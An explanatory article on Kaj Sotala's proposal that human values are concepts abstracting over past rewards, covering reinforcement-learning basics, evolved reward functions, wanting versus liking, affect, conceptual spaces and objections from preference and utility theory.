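# Human values as concepts formed from past rewards, and the objections to reward-based accounts of value

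## What do reward, value and concept mean here?

A reward-based account of value explains or defines what people care about by the rewards they receive during their lives. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, twentieth-century behaviourist psychologists thought that trial and error could train any behaviour, including high-level human behaviour. Computer scientists have since made the idea more precise. Kaj Sotala wrote *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) for designers of machines that would learn what people value and act on it. Sotala proposed that human values are concepts which abstract over previously rewarded situations and which people come to value for their own sake.

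A four-year-old girl's parents praise her whenever she shares a toy. As an adult, she cares about fairness. She is angry when a colleague loses a promotion to the manager's nephew, although nobody will thank her for objecting and she may be worse off for it. Perhaps the praise made her care about fairness, and she would now care about something else if her parents had praised something else. Or perhaps it only drew her attention to something children come to care about anyway. Deciding between these explanations requires more precise terms than everyday speech offers, and most of them come from the theory of reinforcement learning.

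### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, whether an animal or a program, learns what to do from rewards alone, without being shown the right action. At each step, the agent is in some situation, called a state. It takes an action, receives a reward, and enters a new state. The reward is a single number, which may be negative. The reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each state or outcome gives.

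An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly, because good things often lie several dull steps away. The theory therefore counts the whole run of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, does the shrinking: if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, for 9 one step later and for 7.29 three steps later. The value function gives, for each situation s, the total that the agent can expect from there on:

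V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is an average over whatever the agent cannot foresee. The total reward depends on the agent's own behaviour as well as on the world. For example, a child who never shares can expect little praise from a situation where she could share.

The agent does not know V(s) at the start. It makes a guess and corrects the guess as it goes. If it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives r on the way, the simplest correction is

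V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent now has reason to expect minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the guess moves. The philosopher Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, borrows a comparison with weather forecasts. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday only 60%. The forecaster doesn't have to wait until Saturday to learn from this, because Tuesday's forecast is already a reason to lower Monday's.

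Now the girl. Suppose she passes through two situations in turn. A friend reaches for her toy; she hands it over, and then the friend is playing with it while her mother looks on. Praise follows, worth 10, and the episode ends. Let α be 0.5 and γ 0.9, let both estimates start at 0, and let her share every time. On the first afternoon the estimate for the reaching friend stays at 0, because no reward has come yet and the next situation also stands at 0. The praise then lifts the estimate for the friend at play to 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5. On the second afternoon the earlier moment gains too:

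0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

Her mother has never praised her at that moment, but it now has some value because value has passed back to it from the next moment. After enough afternoons, the two estimates settle at 9 and 10.

Once the praise stops, each afternoon halves the estimate for the friend at play, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, and the estimate for the earlier moment then falls too. A learner this simple ends up indifferent to sharing, unless some other reward replaces the praise. The woman who minds about the promotion has not become indifferent, and a reward-based account needs to explain the difference.

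### Means and ends

The arithmetic separates reward now from reward expected later. In Haas's example, drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding in itself, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, draws the same contrast between the expected value of actions and the reward of outcomes. Aronowitz's example is ordering an ice cream, which has a high expected reward but a low reward because the eating is still to come.

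Philosophers have an older pair of terms for something similar. A person values a thing as a means (instrumentally) when she values it for what it leads to, and for its own sake (intrinsically) when she would still value it if it led to nothing else that she values. Most people value a coffee grinder as a means, and would put it away if a doctor forbade them coffee. The adult in the example still values fairness after it stops bringing rewards.

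Aronowitz says that the two distinctions correspond only loosely. Reward happens to an agent at a moment, but people also care about things they will never experience, such as what becomes of their grandchildren after their own death, and not merely as steps towards a later reward. Aronowitz sets up a "Simple Reward Theory" in order to argue that it is incomplete. On this theory, to value something is to experience reward while in the presence of, or taking part in, states of the world linked to its existence or well-being. The woman would then value fairness if fair dealings reward her when she meets them.

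The word "value" causes confusion throughout this topic because it has two meanings. A value function is a forecast of reward, while a human value is something a person cares about, like friendship or fairness. If human values turned out to be made of reward forecasts, that would be a substantial discovery, not something true by definition.

### Three things called reward

"Reward" is just as ambiguous. In the girl's story it may mean an outside event, such as her mother saying "well done", or whatever her brain does in response, or the 10 in the equation, which is a number a scientist chose for a model.

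An animal's response to an outside event can reverse even when the event stays the same. Sotala cites an experiment on rats and very salty water, which rats ordinarily dislike and avoid. After the experimenters deprived them of salt, the rats wanted and liked the water, and they wanted it even before they had tasted it in that condition.

In a video game, the designer writes the reward function, but an animal has no designer to specify its rewards. Haas reports what Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward: the taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the organism as sensations like any others, and the organism itself must somehow treat them as good. One proposal is that evolution supplied mechanisms that turn certain sensations into pleasure. Another, compatible with the first, is that people also set themselves goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school,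 and that reward reflects how far they still are from reaching them.

Psychologists sort the outside events by whether their effect is innate or learned. Primary reinforcers work without training; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists sugar, water, pain and some social signals. Money is a conditioned (or secondary) reinforcer, because it became rewarding by being paired with earlier rewards. Praise could be either, since a warm voice and a smile may please an infant innately, but the words "well done" please a child only after the child learns to associate them with other rewards.

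The best-studied candidate for the brain's reward signal is the firing of dopamine neurons, which release a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. This firing resembles the prediction error in the bracket more than it resembles reward. De Font-Reaulx (2026) gives an example in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk to philosophers. A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1, so the error is 1 and the estimate for the sound goes up. Once the sound fully predicts the cheese, the cheese brings no error, though the mouse presumably enjoys it as much as before. But dopamine carries more than prediction errors, and according to the encyclopedia, whether animals learn from a single number is an open question. The r in the equation is best read as shorthand for the combined effect of many signals.

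De Font-Reaulx also points out that in standard models the same number drives the agent's learning and is what the agent tries to maximise. This need not be true of a person, so the girl may learn from praise without trying to get it.

### Wanting, liking and affect

Experiments on animals suggest that dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards but does not produce the pleasure of getting them. Many neuroscientists long thought that it did produce pleasure, which seems the natural thing to identify with reward in the brain. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how an experiment with an unexpected result changed their own minds. Infants, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their faces give a rough measure of enjoyment. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two regions deep in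 the brain never ate or drank of their own accord. When the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, however, the rats licked their lips just as healthy rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made animals pursue food harder, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

Wanting is being drawn to something, and liking is enjoying it. People show the split as well. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. In another study Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. They reported that both were worthless salt water, but still pressed the cocaine button more.

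"Wanting" in this research is a technical term for a pull that cues set off and that can operate without awareness. It differs from a considered desire, such as wanting to speak up after thinking about fairness. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's theory, which disputes that wanting is deeply separate from the emotion felt on receiving a reward. In his theory, the same specification of a goal, genetic or learned, accounts for both that emotion and working towards the reward, and the dissociation is only "apparent". The two positions are closer than they look, because the rat experiments strictly show only that damage can disrupt the two processes separately, and both could still have the same source. Most of this evidence concerns food and drugs, and it is unknown how much of it applies to caring about justice.

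Affect, the broader term, is the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to an experience or an idea. The word "cheat" can carry affect even when no cheat is present. Affect matters to a theory of values because such a theory has to deal with feelings about general things like cheating as well as about particular experiences like tasting sugar.

### Concepts as regions

An update changes the estimate for one situation, but the girl never meets quite the same situation twice. Her toys and friends change, and decades later the situations involve promotions. To apply what she has learned, she must treat some new situations as similar to old ones. The equations assume this grouping, along with the division of the world into situations (the agent's state space). Concepts are one way a mind might group situations.

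What concepts are is contested. Sotala uses the word loosely, for points or regions in a conceptual space, with higher-level concepts based partly on lower-level ones. This picture comes from psychology. According to *Conceptual Spaces for Conceptual Engineering?*, people seem to classify a new item by judging how much it resembles a typical case, or several familiar ones, rather than by checking it against a list of features. Philosophers long treated concepts as such lists, so that to be human is to be a mammal, rational, four-limbed and so on.

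Similarity can be represented as distance in a space, and colour is the standard example. Every shade has a position on three dimensions (hue, lightness and saturation), and the closer two shades are, the more alike they look. Researchers usually build such spaces by collecting many similarity judgments and computing the arrangement of points that fits them best. The concept "red" is a region of the colour space. *Spaces in the Brain* explains the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that such regions are convex, which means that anything between two reds is also red. A convex region has a middle and edges, which explains why some reds are better examples than others. The theory needs some such restriction because countless possible regions match no concept anybody has. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, leave open which regions qualify as concepts,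 but suggest that they are the cells of an optimally designed space.

Fairness would be a region of this kind, with the shared toy and the evenly cut cake near the middle and perhaps a lottery towards the edge. *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* includes a "moral" space, in quotation marks, among its examples. But its dimensions are much harder to specify than those of colour. The toy is close to the cake if nearness depends on how equal the shares are, but closer to a tidy bedroom if it depends on who pleased a parent.

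### Cause, nature and worth

The question about the girl contains at least three questions. The first is what caused her to care about fairness. The second is what her caring consists in, which could be a stored forecast of reward, a feeling attached to a concept, or a readiness to choose one way rather than another. The third is whether fairness is worth caring about.

Knowing what causes values does not settle what values are, though some definitions of value include the cause. The word "sunburn" works this way, since an identical burn from a lamp is not a sunburn. It is still a burn, because a burn is damaged skin, whatever damaged it. A theorist who holds only that rewards cause values treats a value like a burn, and can accept a few values that arose some other way as minor exceptions. If the theorist instead defines values by their reward history, a value is like a sunburn, and a value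 with no rewards behind it is impossible, so finding one would refute the theory.

Whether something is worth valuing is a separate question from why someone values it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* examines Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that goals and purposes can all be understood as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. It asks whether this explains human goals, and separately whether it can or should guide thinking about how people ought to decide. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man named Kurt who pursues holiness in everything he does. A psychologist could explain Kurt completely even if there is no such thing as holiness. Likewise, if the girl's parents had praised her for grabbing other children's toys and she had learned the lesson, the same equation would describe how she came to value grabbing, but it would not settle whether she should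 value it.

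## What does the definition say, step by step?

Sotala first argues that preferences cannot define values, because they leave out why people choose as they do. He then asks what values do for an organism that has to learn how to live in surroundings its ancestors never met. The argument has six steps:

1. Natural selection favours organisms whose actions help them and their relatives to leave surviving offspring. No organism can observe how an action changes that lifetime total, but it can feel hunger, pain and pleasure. Selection therefore favours organisms that find adaptive things rewarding.
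2. To reach rewards that lie several actions away, an organism needs a value function as well as a reward function.
3. A value function works well only if the organism can tell which situations are alike and give them similar estimates.
4. Organisms should therefore develop concepts that group situations by the rewards they offer.
5. People attach affect to their concepts, and this affect may hold at least part of the value function.
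6. Human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value those concepts, and the situations associated with them, for their own sake.

The steps before the one about concepts would hold for any animal that learns. The phrase "for their own sake" appears only at the end, and nothing earlier in the argument establishes it.

### From fitness to reward

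Most work on reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From*, asked what would make one reward function better than another for an evolved learner. They imagine an agent born into one of many possible environments. It lives out its life using some reward function r, and a fitness function F then scores the whole history h of that life. The optimal reward function r* is the one that produces the highest fitness on average:

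r* = arg max E[F(h)]

"Arg max" picks the r with the highest result, and E is an average over the environments and over chance events within each life. The agent only tries to collect as much r as it can, and it never observes F.

It might seem that r* should reward gains in fitness and nothing else. Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one life to the next. Eating kept the animal from being hungry for one time step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing. But a thirsty animal could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and the best one gave these rewards:

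| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04, although water contributes nothing to fitness directly. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a similar penalty. The penalty had to be about the right size, because animals rewarded too much for not being thirsty did not eat often enough.

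No reward function could specify where the water was, since that changed with each life. Each animal had to learn the location and store it in its value function. This distinction between reward and value functions is useful to Sotala because, even if everyone were born with the same reward function, people who grew up in different places would learn to value different things.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a second experiment in which the food was inside boxes and appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. For a hungry animal, the best reward function made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than a closed one (−0.01 against −0.05). Animals with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and they already knew how to get the food when it appeared. Sotala uses this result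 to explain why children enjoy play and exploration before either has brought them anything else.

These worlds are very small, and the researchers found the winning reward functions by trying a long list of candidates, not by simulating evolution. By definition, the optimal reward function cannot do worse than a fitness-based one. The experiments add an example of how the two can differ. Natural selection may not reach the optimum, since it can only work with the variants that arise. But Sotala mainly needs the weaker claim that organisms tend to find things rewarding if similar things were adaptive for their ancestors.

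### Why several situations become one concept

Sotala's own example has five situations, s1 to s5. In s1, a certain action brings a reward. In each of s2 to s5, some action leads to s1. He expects an organism to form a single concept that covers s2 to s5, and expects that concept to be more similar to the concept of s1 than to the concept of a situation many actions away.

Numbers show why. Let the action in s1 bring a reward of 10 and end the episode, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Then

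V(s1) = 10

V(s2) = V(s3) = V(s4) = V(s5) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

A situation ten steps before s1 is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5.

For the four-year-old, s1 could be the moment another child has her toy and her mother is about to praise her. In s2 to s5, a friend reaches for her doll, a cousin asks for a crayon, her brother wants the tricycle, and a neighbour's child points at her blocks. Ten steps earlier, she was putting on her shoes.

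Suppose she already has the right estimate for s1, her learning rate is 0.5, and her other estimates start at 0. If she treats the doll, the crayon, the tricycle and the blocks as unrelated, one experience with each raises its estimate to 4.5. If she treats them as four cases of one thing, all four experiences update a single estimate, which rises to 4.5, 6.75, 7.9 and then 8.4, close to the correct value of 9. When a new child asks for a ball, her estimate then starts at 8.4 instead of 0.

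Pooling helps because the correct answer is the same in all four cases. If she also included putting on her shoes, the shared estimate would fall between 3.5 and 9 and be wrong for everything in the group. A learner therefore does better with a concept that covers the four requests but not the shoes.

Equal value is not enough to make a concept, though. If opening the biscuit tin is one step away from a biscuit worth 10, it is worth 9, the same as sharing toys, but nobody has a concept that covers just those two things. In Sotala's example, s2 to s5 have the same value and also all lead to s1. His concepts depend both on how much reward can be expected from a situation and on how easily one situation leads to another.

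As evidence that learners do organise situations this way, Sotala cites a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play 49 Atari video games. When researchers examined how it represented screens from one game, Space Invaders, they found that screens with similar expected scores had representations close together even if they looked different, while similar-looking screens with different expected scores were further apart. Sotala calls this a primitive concept space. The result is fairly weak evidence about people, because DeepMind had trained the program to estimate future scores, so one would expect its internal representations to reflect them. But it does show that a learner can group situations by what they lead to without being told which ones belong together.

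### Affect as the store of expected reward

A learner must store its estimates, and Sotala suggests that people store them at least partly in the feelings attached to their concepts. For example, an adult who learned as a child that cheating ends badly would find the idea of cheating unpleasant. If he is right, these feelings should influence people's choices, change with their needs, and spread from an outcome to the things that lead to it.

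There is good evidence that feelings influence choices. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, propose that people often consult an "affect pool" of good and bad associations instead of weighing pros and cons. They describe an experiment by the neurologist Antonio Damasio in which people drew cards from four decks. Some decks paid well but occasionally brought a catastrophic loss. Most players learned to avoid those decks, but patients with damage to the frontal lobes did not. The patients had normal skin responses when they won or lost money, but none when they were about to choose from a dangerous deck. In reinforcement learning terms, they reacted to rewards but seemed not to anticipate them. This is close to the evidence Sotala needs, because it suggests that a feeling before the choice serves as a value function.

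In another experiment, Finucane and others found that when they made a technology seem riskier, people also thought it less beneficial, and when they made it seem more beneficial, people thought it less risky. Both judgments seemed to come from one overall feeling about the technology. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between the two judgments, across three technologies. The one exception was that emphasising that a technology had few benefits did not change how risky people thought it was.

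Sotala bases the claim that affect changes with need on the salt-deprived rats and on an example from evolutionary psychology. A person walking alone at night starts to see the surroundings as either safe or dangerous, and a familiar route becomes unpleasant. He illustrates the spread of affect with someone afraid of snakes who turns down a trip to the zoo. The person may become anxious about any occasion when someone might suggest the zoo, and later about whatever might lead to such an occasion. This resembles how value passed back from the praise to the moment when the friend reached for the toy. But the description comes from a self-help book on therapy, and fear could also spread because the situations look alike or because the person keeps thinking about them.

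Affect is sometimes a poor record of expected reward. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate a bet that offered 7 chances in 36 of winning $9, and otherwise nothing. The average rating was 9.4 out of 20. Adding a loss of 5 cents for the other 29 chances lowered the expected winnings from $1.75 to about $1.71, but the rating rose to 14.9. When students could choose between the bet and a certain $2, they took the original bet 33.3% of the time and the version with the loss 60.8% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that $9 is hard to judge on its own but feels very good next to a loss of 5 cents. So affect guided the choice, but it rose when expected reward fell.

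Affect can also arise without reward. Slovic and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 experiments in which people came to like faces, sounds or nonsense phrases simply because they had encountered them repeatedly. These results are compatible with Sotala's claim, which is only that affect might hold part of the value function. But they mean that someone who knew all of a person's feelings about her concepts could not infer from those feelings alone which rewards she expected.

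### Why liking and not wanting

People can want something without liking it, or like it without wanting it, so Sotala has to say which of the two matters for values. He chooses liking, based on an intuition that the things people like are closer to what truly matters to them, whereas wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

The choice of liking over wanting is awkward for the rest of the argument. A value function and wanting both concern the future, while liking is mostly a response to what has already arrived. Singh and colleagues see a close parallel between the way a value function directs an agent and "incentive salience", the technical name for wanting. If the aim were only to find where the brain stores its forecasts, wanting would be at least as good a candidate. Sotala prefers liking because he is also looking for the values that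 a machine ought to respect, and he doesn't want it to treat a drug craving as one of them. That aim is reasonable, but it means the definition already includes a judgment about which motives are important.

### Emotions and moral intuitions

Most of what adults care about is hard to explain by food, pain and praise alone. Sotala widens the range by turning to appraisal theories of emotion, which hold that an emotion results from how a person evaluates an event. Sadness, for example, may result from judging that something valued is gone for good. Physically different events can cause the same emotion if people evaluate them the same way. The psychologists Roseman and Smith imagine a future in which people can clone themselves. In their example, a man who wants this ability and believes he has lost it will feel sad, just as someone does after losing a first love.

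Emotions could therefore help a learner in two ways. They mark situations as alike in some respect that mattered during human evolution, and they feel good or bad, so they can serve as rewards themselves. Sotala cites a simulation by Marinier and Laird in which an agent with simple emotions of this sort received feedback on the way to its goal. It learned faster than an ordinary agent, which received feedback only when it reached the goal.

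Sotala then connects the account to morality through psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, which holds that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people come up with reasons afterwards. Haidt's best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in private, using two kinds of contraception, and are glad they did. Most people say at once that it was wrong. Many then give reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk of birth defects. On Sotala's reading, the concept of incest already carries strong negative affect, which produces the judgment.

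Culture shapes such intuitions too. Haidt describes temples in the Indian state of Orissa where foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may go into the inner sanctum. A child who grows up with these rules has to learn which behaviour belongs in which zone. Sotala thinks that she will develop concepts of purity to do this, perhaps without noticing, and that more abstract ideas such as sacredness will later seem natural to her because they have a similar structure. This is one of the clearest examples of the definition, since a practical need to behave correctly produces a concept that also applies outside the temple. However, Sotala cites no study that tested this interpretation of Haidt's example.

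### A forecast or an end in itself?

Sotala's paper defines values in two ways. In the abstract, they are mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying affect. In the main text, they are concepts that people value for their own sake. The two definitions are hard to reconcile. A forecast of reward falls when the rewards stop, as the girl's estimates did once the praise ended, but something valued for its own sake should not lose its value then.

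A diagram in the paper shows various sources of reward giving value to various concepts. Some of these concepts become "intrinsic" values, which people keep even if the connection to the original reward disappears. Others are instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the connection disappears. Sotala does not explain what determines which concepts become intrinsic values.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala was a research associate, summarizes the same two ideas in its announcement *New paper*. According to this summary, people's preferences correspond to the rewards they expect, and over their lives they also come to inherently value the states that lead to high reward.

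One way to reconcile them is to take "for its own sake" in a weak sense, but that sense does not meet the test in Sotala's diagram. An agent with a value function decides by using a stored estimate, without tracing each action all the way to a reward. The girl may therefore hand over her toy because sharing seems good to her, without thinking of praise. But this would be true of any program that uses a value function, and the estimate would still fade once the praise stopped.

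Another possibility is that the estimate survives because nothing corrects it. According to *Reward Function Design*, an introductory guide for AI researchers, training tends to bring a learned value function into line with the real rewards, but the two diverge in situations unlike those in the training. A dispute over a promotion is unlike a dispute over a toy, so this might explain why the woman objects the first time. It is less convincing as an explanation of why she still objects after twenty years of office life in which objecting has brought her nothing.

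Singh and colleagues point out that a conditioned reinforcer loses its power unless it is often paired again with the original reward, whereas animals will keep working for a chance to explore without any such pairing. They conclude that the enjoyment of exploration is inborn. Their work can therefore explain why an animal does some things for their own sake from birth. But Sotala also has to explain how people acquire ends during their lives, which requires some mechanism by which a means becomes an end.

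### How much counts as a reward?

Sotala uses "previously received rewards" broadly. The sources he lists include food and physical pain, the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions, and moral intuitions. He adds that the needs for competence, autonomy and close relationships, which some psychologists consider universal, might also belong on the list, and he does not expect it to be complete.

It is odd that Sotala lists moral intuitions among the sources of reward that give concepts their affect, because in his discussion of incest he explains a moral intuition as the effect of a concept that already carries affect. Emotions raise a similar problem. If sadness is a response to losing something valued, the person must have valued it before she was sad, so the sadness cannot be the original source of that value.

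Sotala could answer that values build on one another. Once a child cares about fairness, an unfair act will upset her, and being upset may teach her to dislike favouritism. This isn't circular as long as the earliest values came from somewhere else. For the aversion to incest, he suggests the Westermarck effect, a hypothesised tendency for people who grow up together to find the thought of sex with each other repellent. But such an aversion is hardly an abstraction from past rewards and punishments. Most people who condemn the brother and sister have never been in a situation like theirs, and no one has punished them for it. Either an inborn aversion counts as part of a person's reward history, or some values do not depend on that history. Counting it broadens the meaning of "reward", so the definition covers many more values, but it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence against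 it.

### Sotala's own assessment

Sotala sees this problem, at least in general terms. One of his requirements for a theory of values is that it make clear, testable predictions. He concludes that his framework is not yet specific enough to make any new ones, and leaves this to later work.

Sotala also says he would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more "utilitarian" judgments, for example that it is right to harm one person to save several. Dual-process theories of moral judgment, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, correctly predicted this; they give a role to deliberate reasoning as well as to emotion. If values consist of concepts loaded with affect, one might expect people with weaker affect to care less about everything, and it is not obvious why their judgments should shift in one particular direction. Sotala says his framework does not yet include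 dual-process theories.

Another gap is that the brain may have several reward-learning systems, and he has not worked out whether his account describes one of them or all of them together. He also admits that he cannot fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes. He can describe an addict's wish to stop as negative affect around the concept of being a drug user, but he cannot fully explain why the addict so often keeps using. He thinks the answer may involve separate parts of the mind, some driven by short-term rewards and others by long-term ones.

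He thinks the framework does better at explaining why values differ between people and change over time. People differ in what rewards them, so they should end up with different values. Those values should also change with experience, because a value function is constantly updated. He also counts it as an advantage that any concept can be a value, but this is part of why the framework makes so few predictions, since it is compatible with any value someone might turn out to hold.

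These criteria come largely from Sotala's earlier blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, in which he asked readers to suggest changes. The later paper omits one of the post's criteria, that a model should explain how values drive behaviour in enough detail for researchers to build simulated agents with similar values and see whether they behave as expected. The 2016 definition would not have met that requirement, because it leaves a programmer to decide whether an agent's values should fade when the rewards stop.

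## How does it differ from defining values as preferences, reward functions or desires?

Economists usually describe what people care about in terms of preferences, many AI researchers in terms of a reward function inferred from behaviour, and some philosophers in terms of desires. All three definitions are more exact than Sotala's, so the case for defining values as concepts depends on what the other three leave out.

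### Preferences and utility

Decision theory starts from choices. Of any two options, a person prefers one, prefers the other, or finds them equally good. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey a few axioms, a utility function can represent them. One axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The function gives each outcome a number, and the person prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

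Suppose the woman who minds about the promotion ranks three outcomes. She would most like her colleague to get the job, would next prefer the post to stay empty, and would least like the manager's nephew to get it. Let the best outcome have a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If she finds an empty post exactly as good as a lottery that gives the colleague a 30% chance of the job and the nephew a 70% chance, then

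U(empty) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

These numbers predict how she will choose among the three outcomes and any gamble on them, but we can't tell from them whether she cares about fairness, is fond of her colleague or can't stand the nephew.

Sotala accepts that economists benefit from treating preferences as black boxes, since they can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. His main objection to defining values as preferences is that a ranking has no internal structure, which he considers a worse problem than people violating the preference axioms. A ranking can't represent conflict within a person, such as an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. It ignores experience, so something a person enjoys counts the same as something she only feels driven to do. It also doesn't explain how preferences change, and it gives no way to extend them to situations she has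 never ranked.

### The children and the trays

Sotala's best example of inner conflict is a game for small children. In *Less Is More*, Carlson, Davis and Leach (2005) showed each child one tray with five sweets and another with two. A puppet received the sweets on whichever tray the child pointed at, and the child received the sweets on the other. All the children had indicated that they preferred five sweets to two. About 90% stated the rule correctly straight away, and the rest did so after a correction. But over 16 turns, the youngest three-year-olds pointed at the tray with two sweets, and so got five, only 49% of the time, compared with 78% for children of about four and a half.

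Someone who inferred preferences from these choices alone would conclude that the youngest children didn't care how many sweets they got. But the three-year-olds' average score hides two clusters, one high and one low. By the same reasoning, those who usually pointed at the five sweets preferred two. The researchers did not report how the children felt about failing. Sotala presumes that they were not happy and would not have liked being described as preferring fewer sweets.

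A second study, with 128 three-year-olds, supports his point more strongly. Some children chose between a picture of an elephant, which stood for five sweets, and a picture of a mouse, which stood for two. They correctly chose the mouse 69% of the time, compared with 49% for children who saw real sweets. Seeing real sweets probably triggered an impulse to point that many children could not hold back, since it is hard to believe that the pictures made children want more sweets.

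An economist could make the child's choice consistent by counting the pointing as part of the outcome. If pointing at a heap of sweets is itself attractive, the child may simply prefer "point at five and get two" to "point at two and get five". But the only reason to redescribe the outcomes this way is a belief about what is going on inside the child, and a definition based on choices alone was supposed to make such beliefs unnecessary.

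### Who owns the sky?

Sotala's example of applying a value to a new case comes from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner owned the air above the land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, somebody had to decide whether every flight was a trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in the opinion that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world" (reproduced by FindLaw). Sotala suggests that the new limit seemed right because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. Nobody could work that out from a preference ranking that placed unlimited ownership above limited ownership, because the ranking would not include the reasons for wanting to own the air.

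In the actual case, low-flying military aircraft so terrified the chickens on the Causbys' North Carolina farm that some flew into the barn walls and died. According to the Federalist Society, the Court rejected unlimited ownership of the air but held by five votes to two that the government had, to an extent, taken the Causbys' property. Douglas argued, in a passage quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that people cannot fully enjoy their land unless they control the "immediate reaches" of the air above it. The judges asked what owning the air was good for and protected ownership as far as it served that purpose.

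This supports Sotala's complaint about rankings more than it supports his own definition. The old concept of landownership formed before aeroplanes existed, so no past reward could have shown how to apply it to them. Reasoning about purposes settled the question. Sotala could say that the purposes are values too, and that affect attached to ideas like a peaceful farm guided the reasoning. He would then need to explain how people reason from one value to another, which his definition does not cover. The example also concerns a public rule, while his definition concerns what an individual cares about.

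### What a defender of utility can reply

A utility function can include much more than Sotala's criticism suggests. A reader of Sotala's earlier blog post on what a model of values should do commented that utility could depend on what someone thinks or knows as well as on the outside world, and might have to if people value free will. Sotala agreed that human values often refer to things that are hard to define as objective states of the world. An economist could therefore assign utility to an addict no longer wanting the drug, or to enjoying a meal rather than just eating it.

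Utility can also depend on a whole history, so that keeping a promise counts for something beyond its results. But in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that allowing richer outcomes makes it easier to describe what people have done and harder to predict what they will do. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, one explanation is that she likes apples more. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits just as well, but has no implications for what she will buy tomorrow.

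Another reply is that utility was never meant to explain why people care about things. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) describes the "as-if" interpretation, on which people choose as if they were maximising utility, so utility summarises their choices and need not correspond to anything in their minds. This is a good defence of economics, but it doesn't help someone who wants to define human values as a utility function, because a summary of the children's choices would still misrepresent what they wanted.

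### Is there one scale of value?

A utility function puts every outcome on the same scale, and Walasek and Brown doubt that people have such a scale. They call two values incommensurable if no higher-level scale exists on which to compare them. They argue that people compare options only in some particular respect, called a covering value.

In their example, a university is choosing between two candidates for a job. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But if teaching and research are incommensurable, it makes no sense to ask whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Trade-offs make sense within one covering value. If being outgoing and being conscientious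 both make someone a better teacher, for example, a lot of one can make up for a slight lack of the other.

Without a common scale, people have to rely on rankings, and rankings can conflict. Suppose the university also cares about collegiality and has three candidates, who rank A, B, C on research; B, C, A on teaching; and C, A, B on collegiality. A then beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so whichever candidate the university appoints, another ranks higher on two of the values. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and Walasek and Brown think this helps explain why people's choices are inconsistent.

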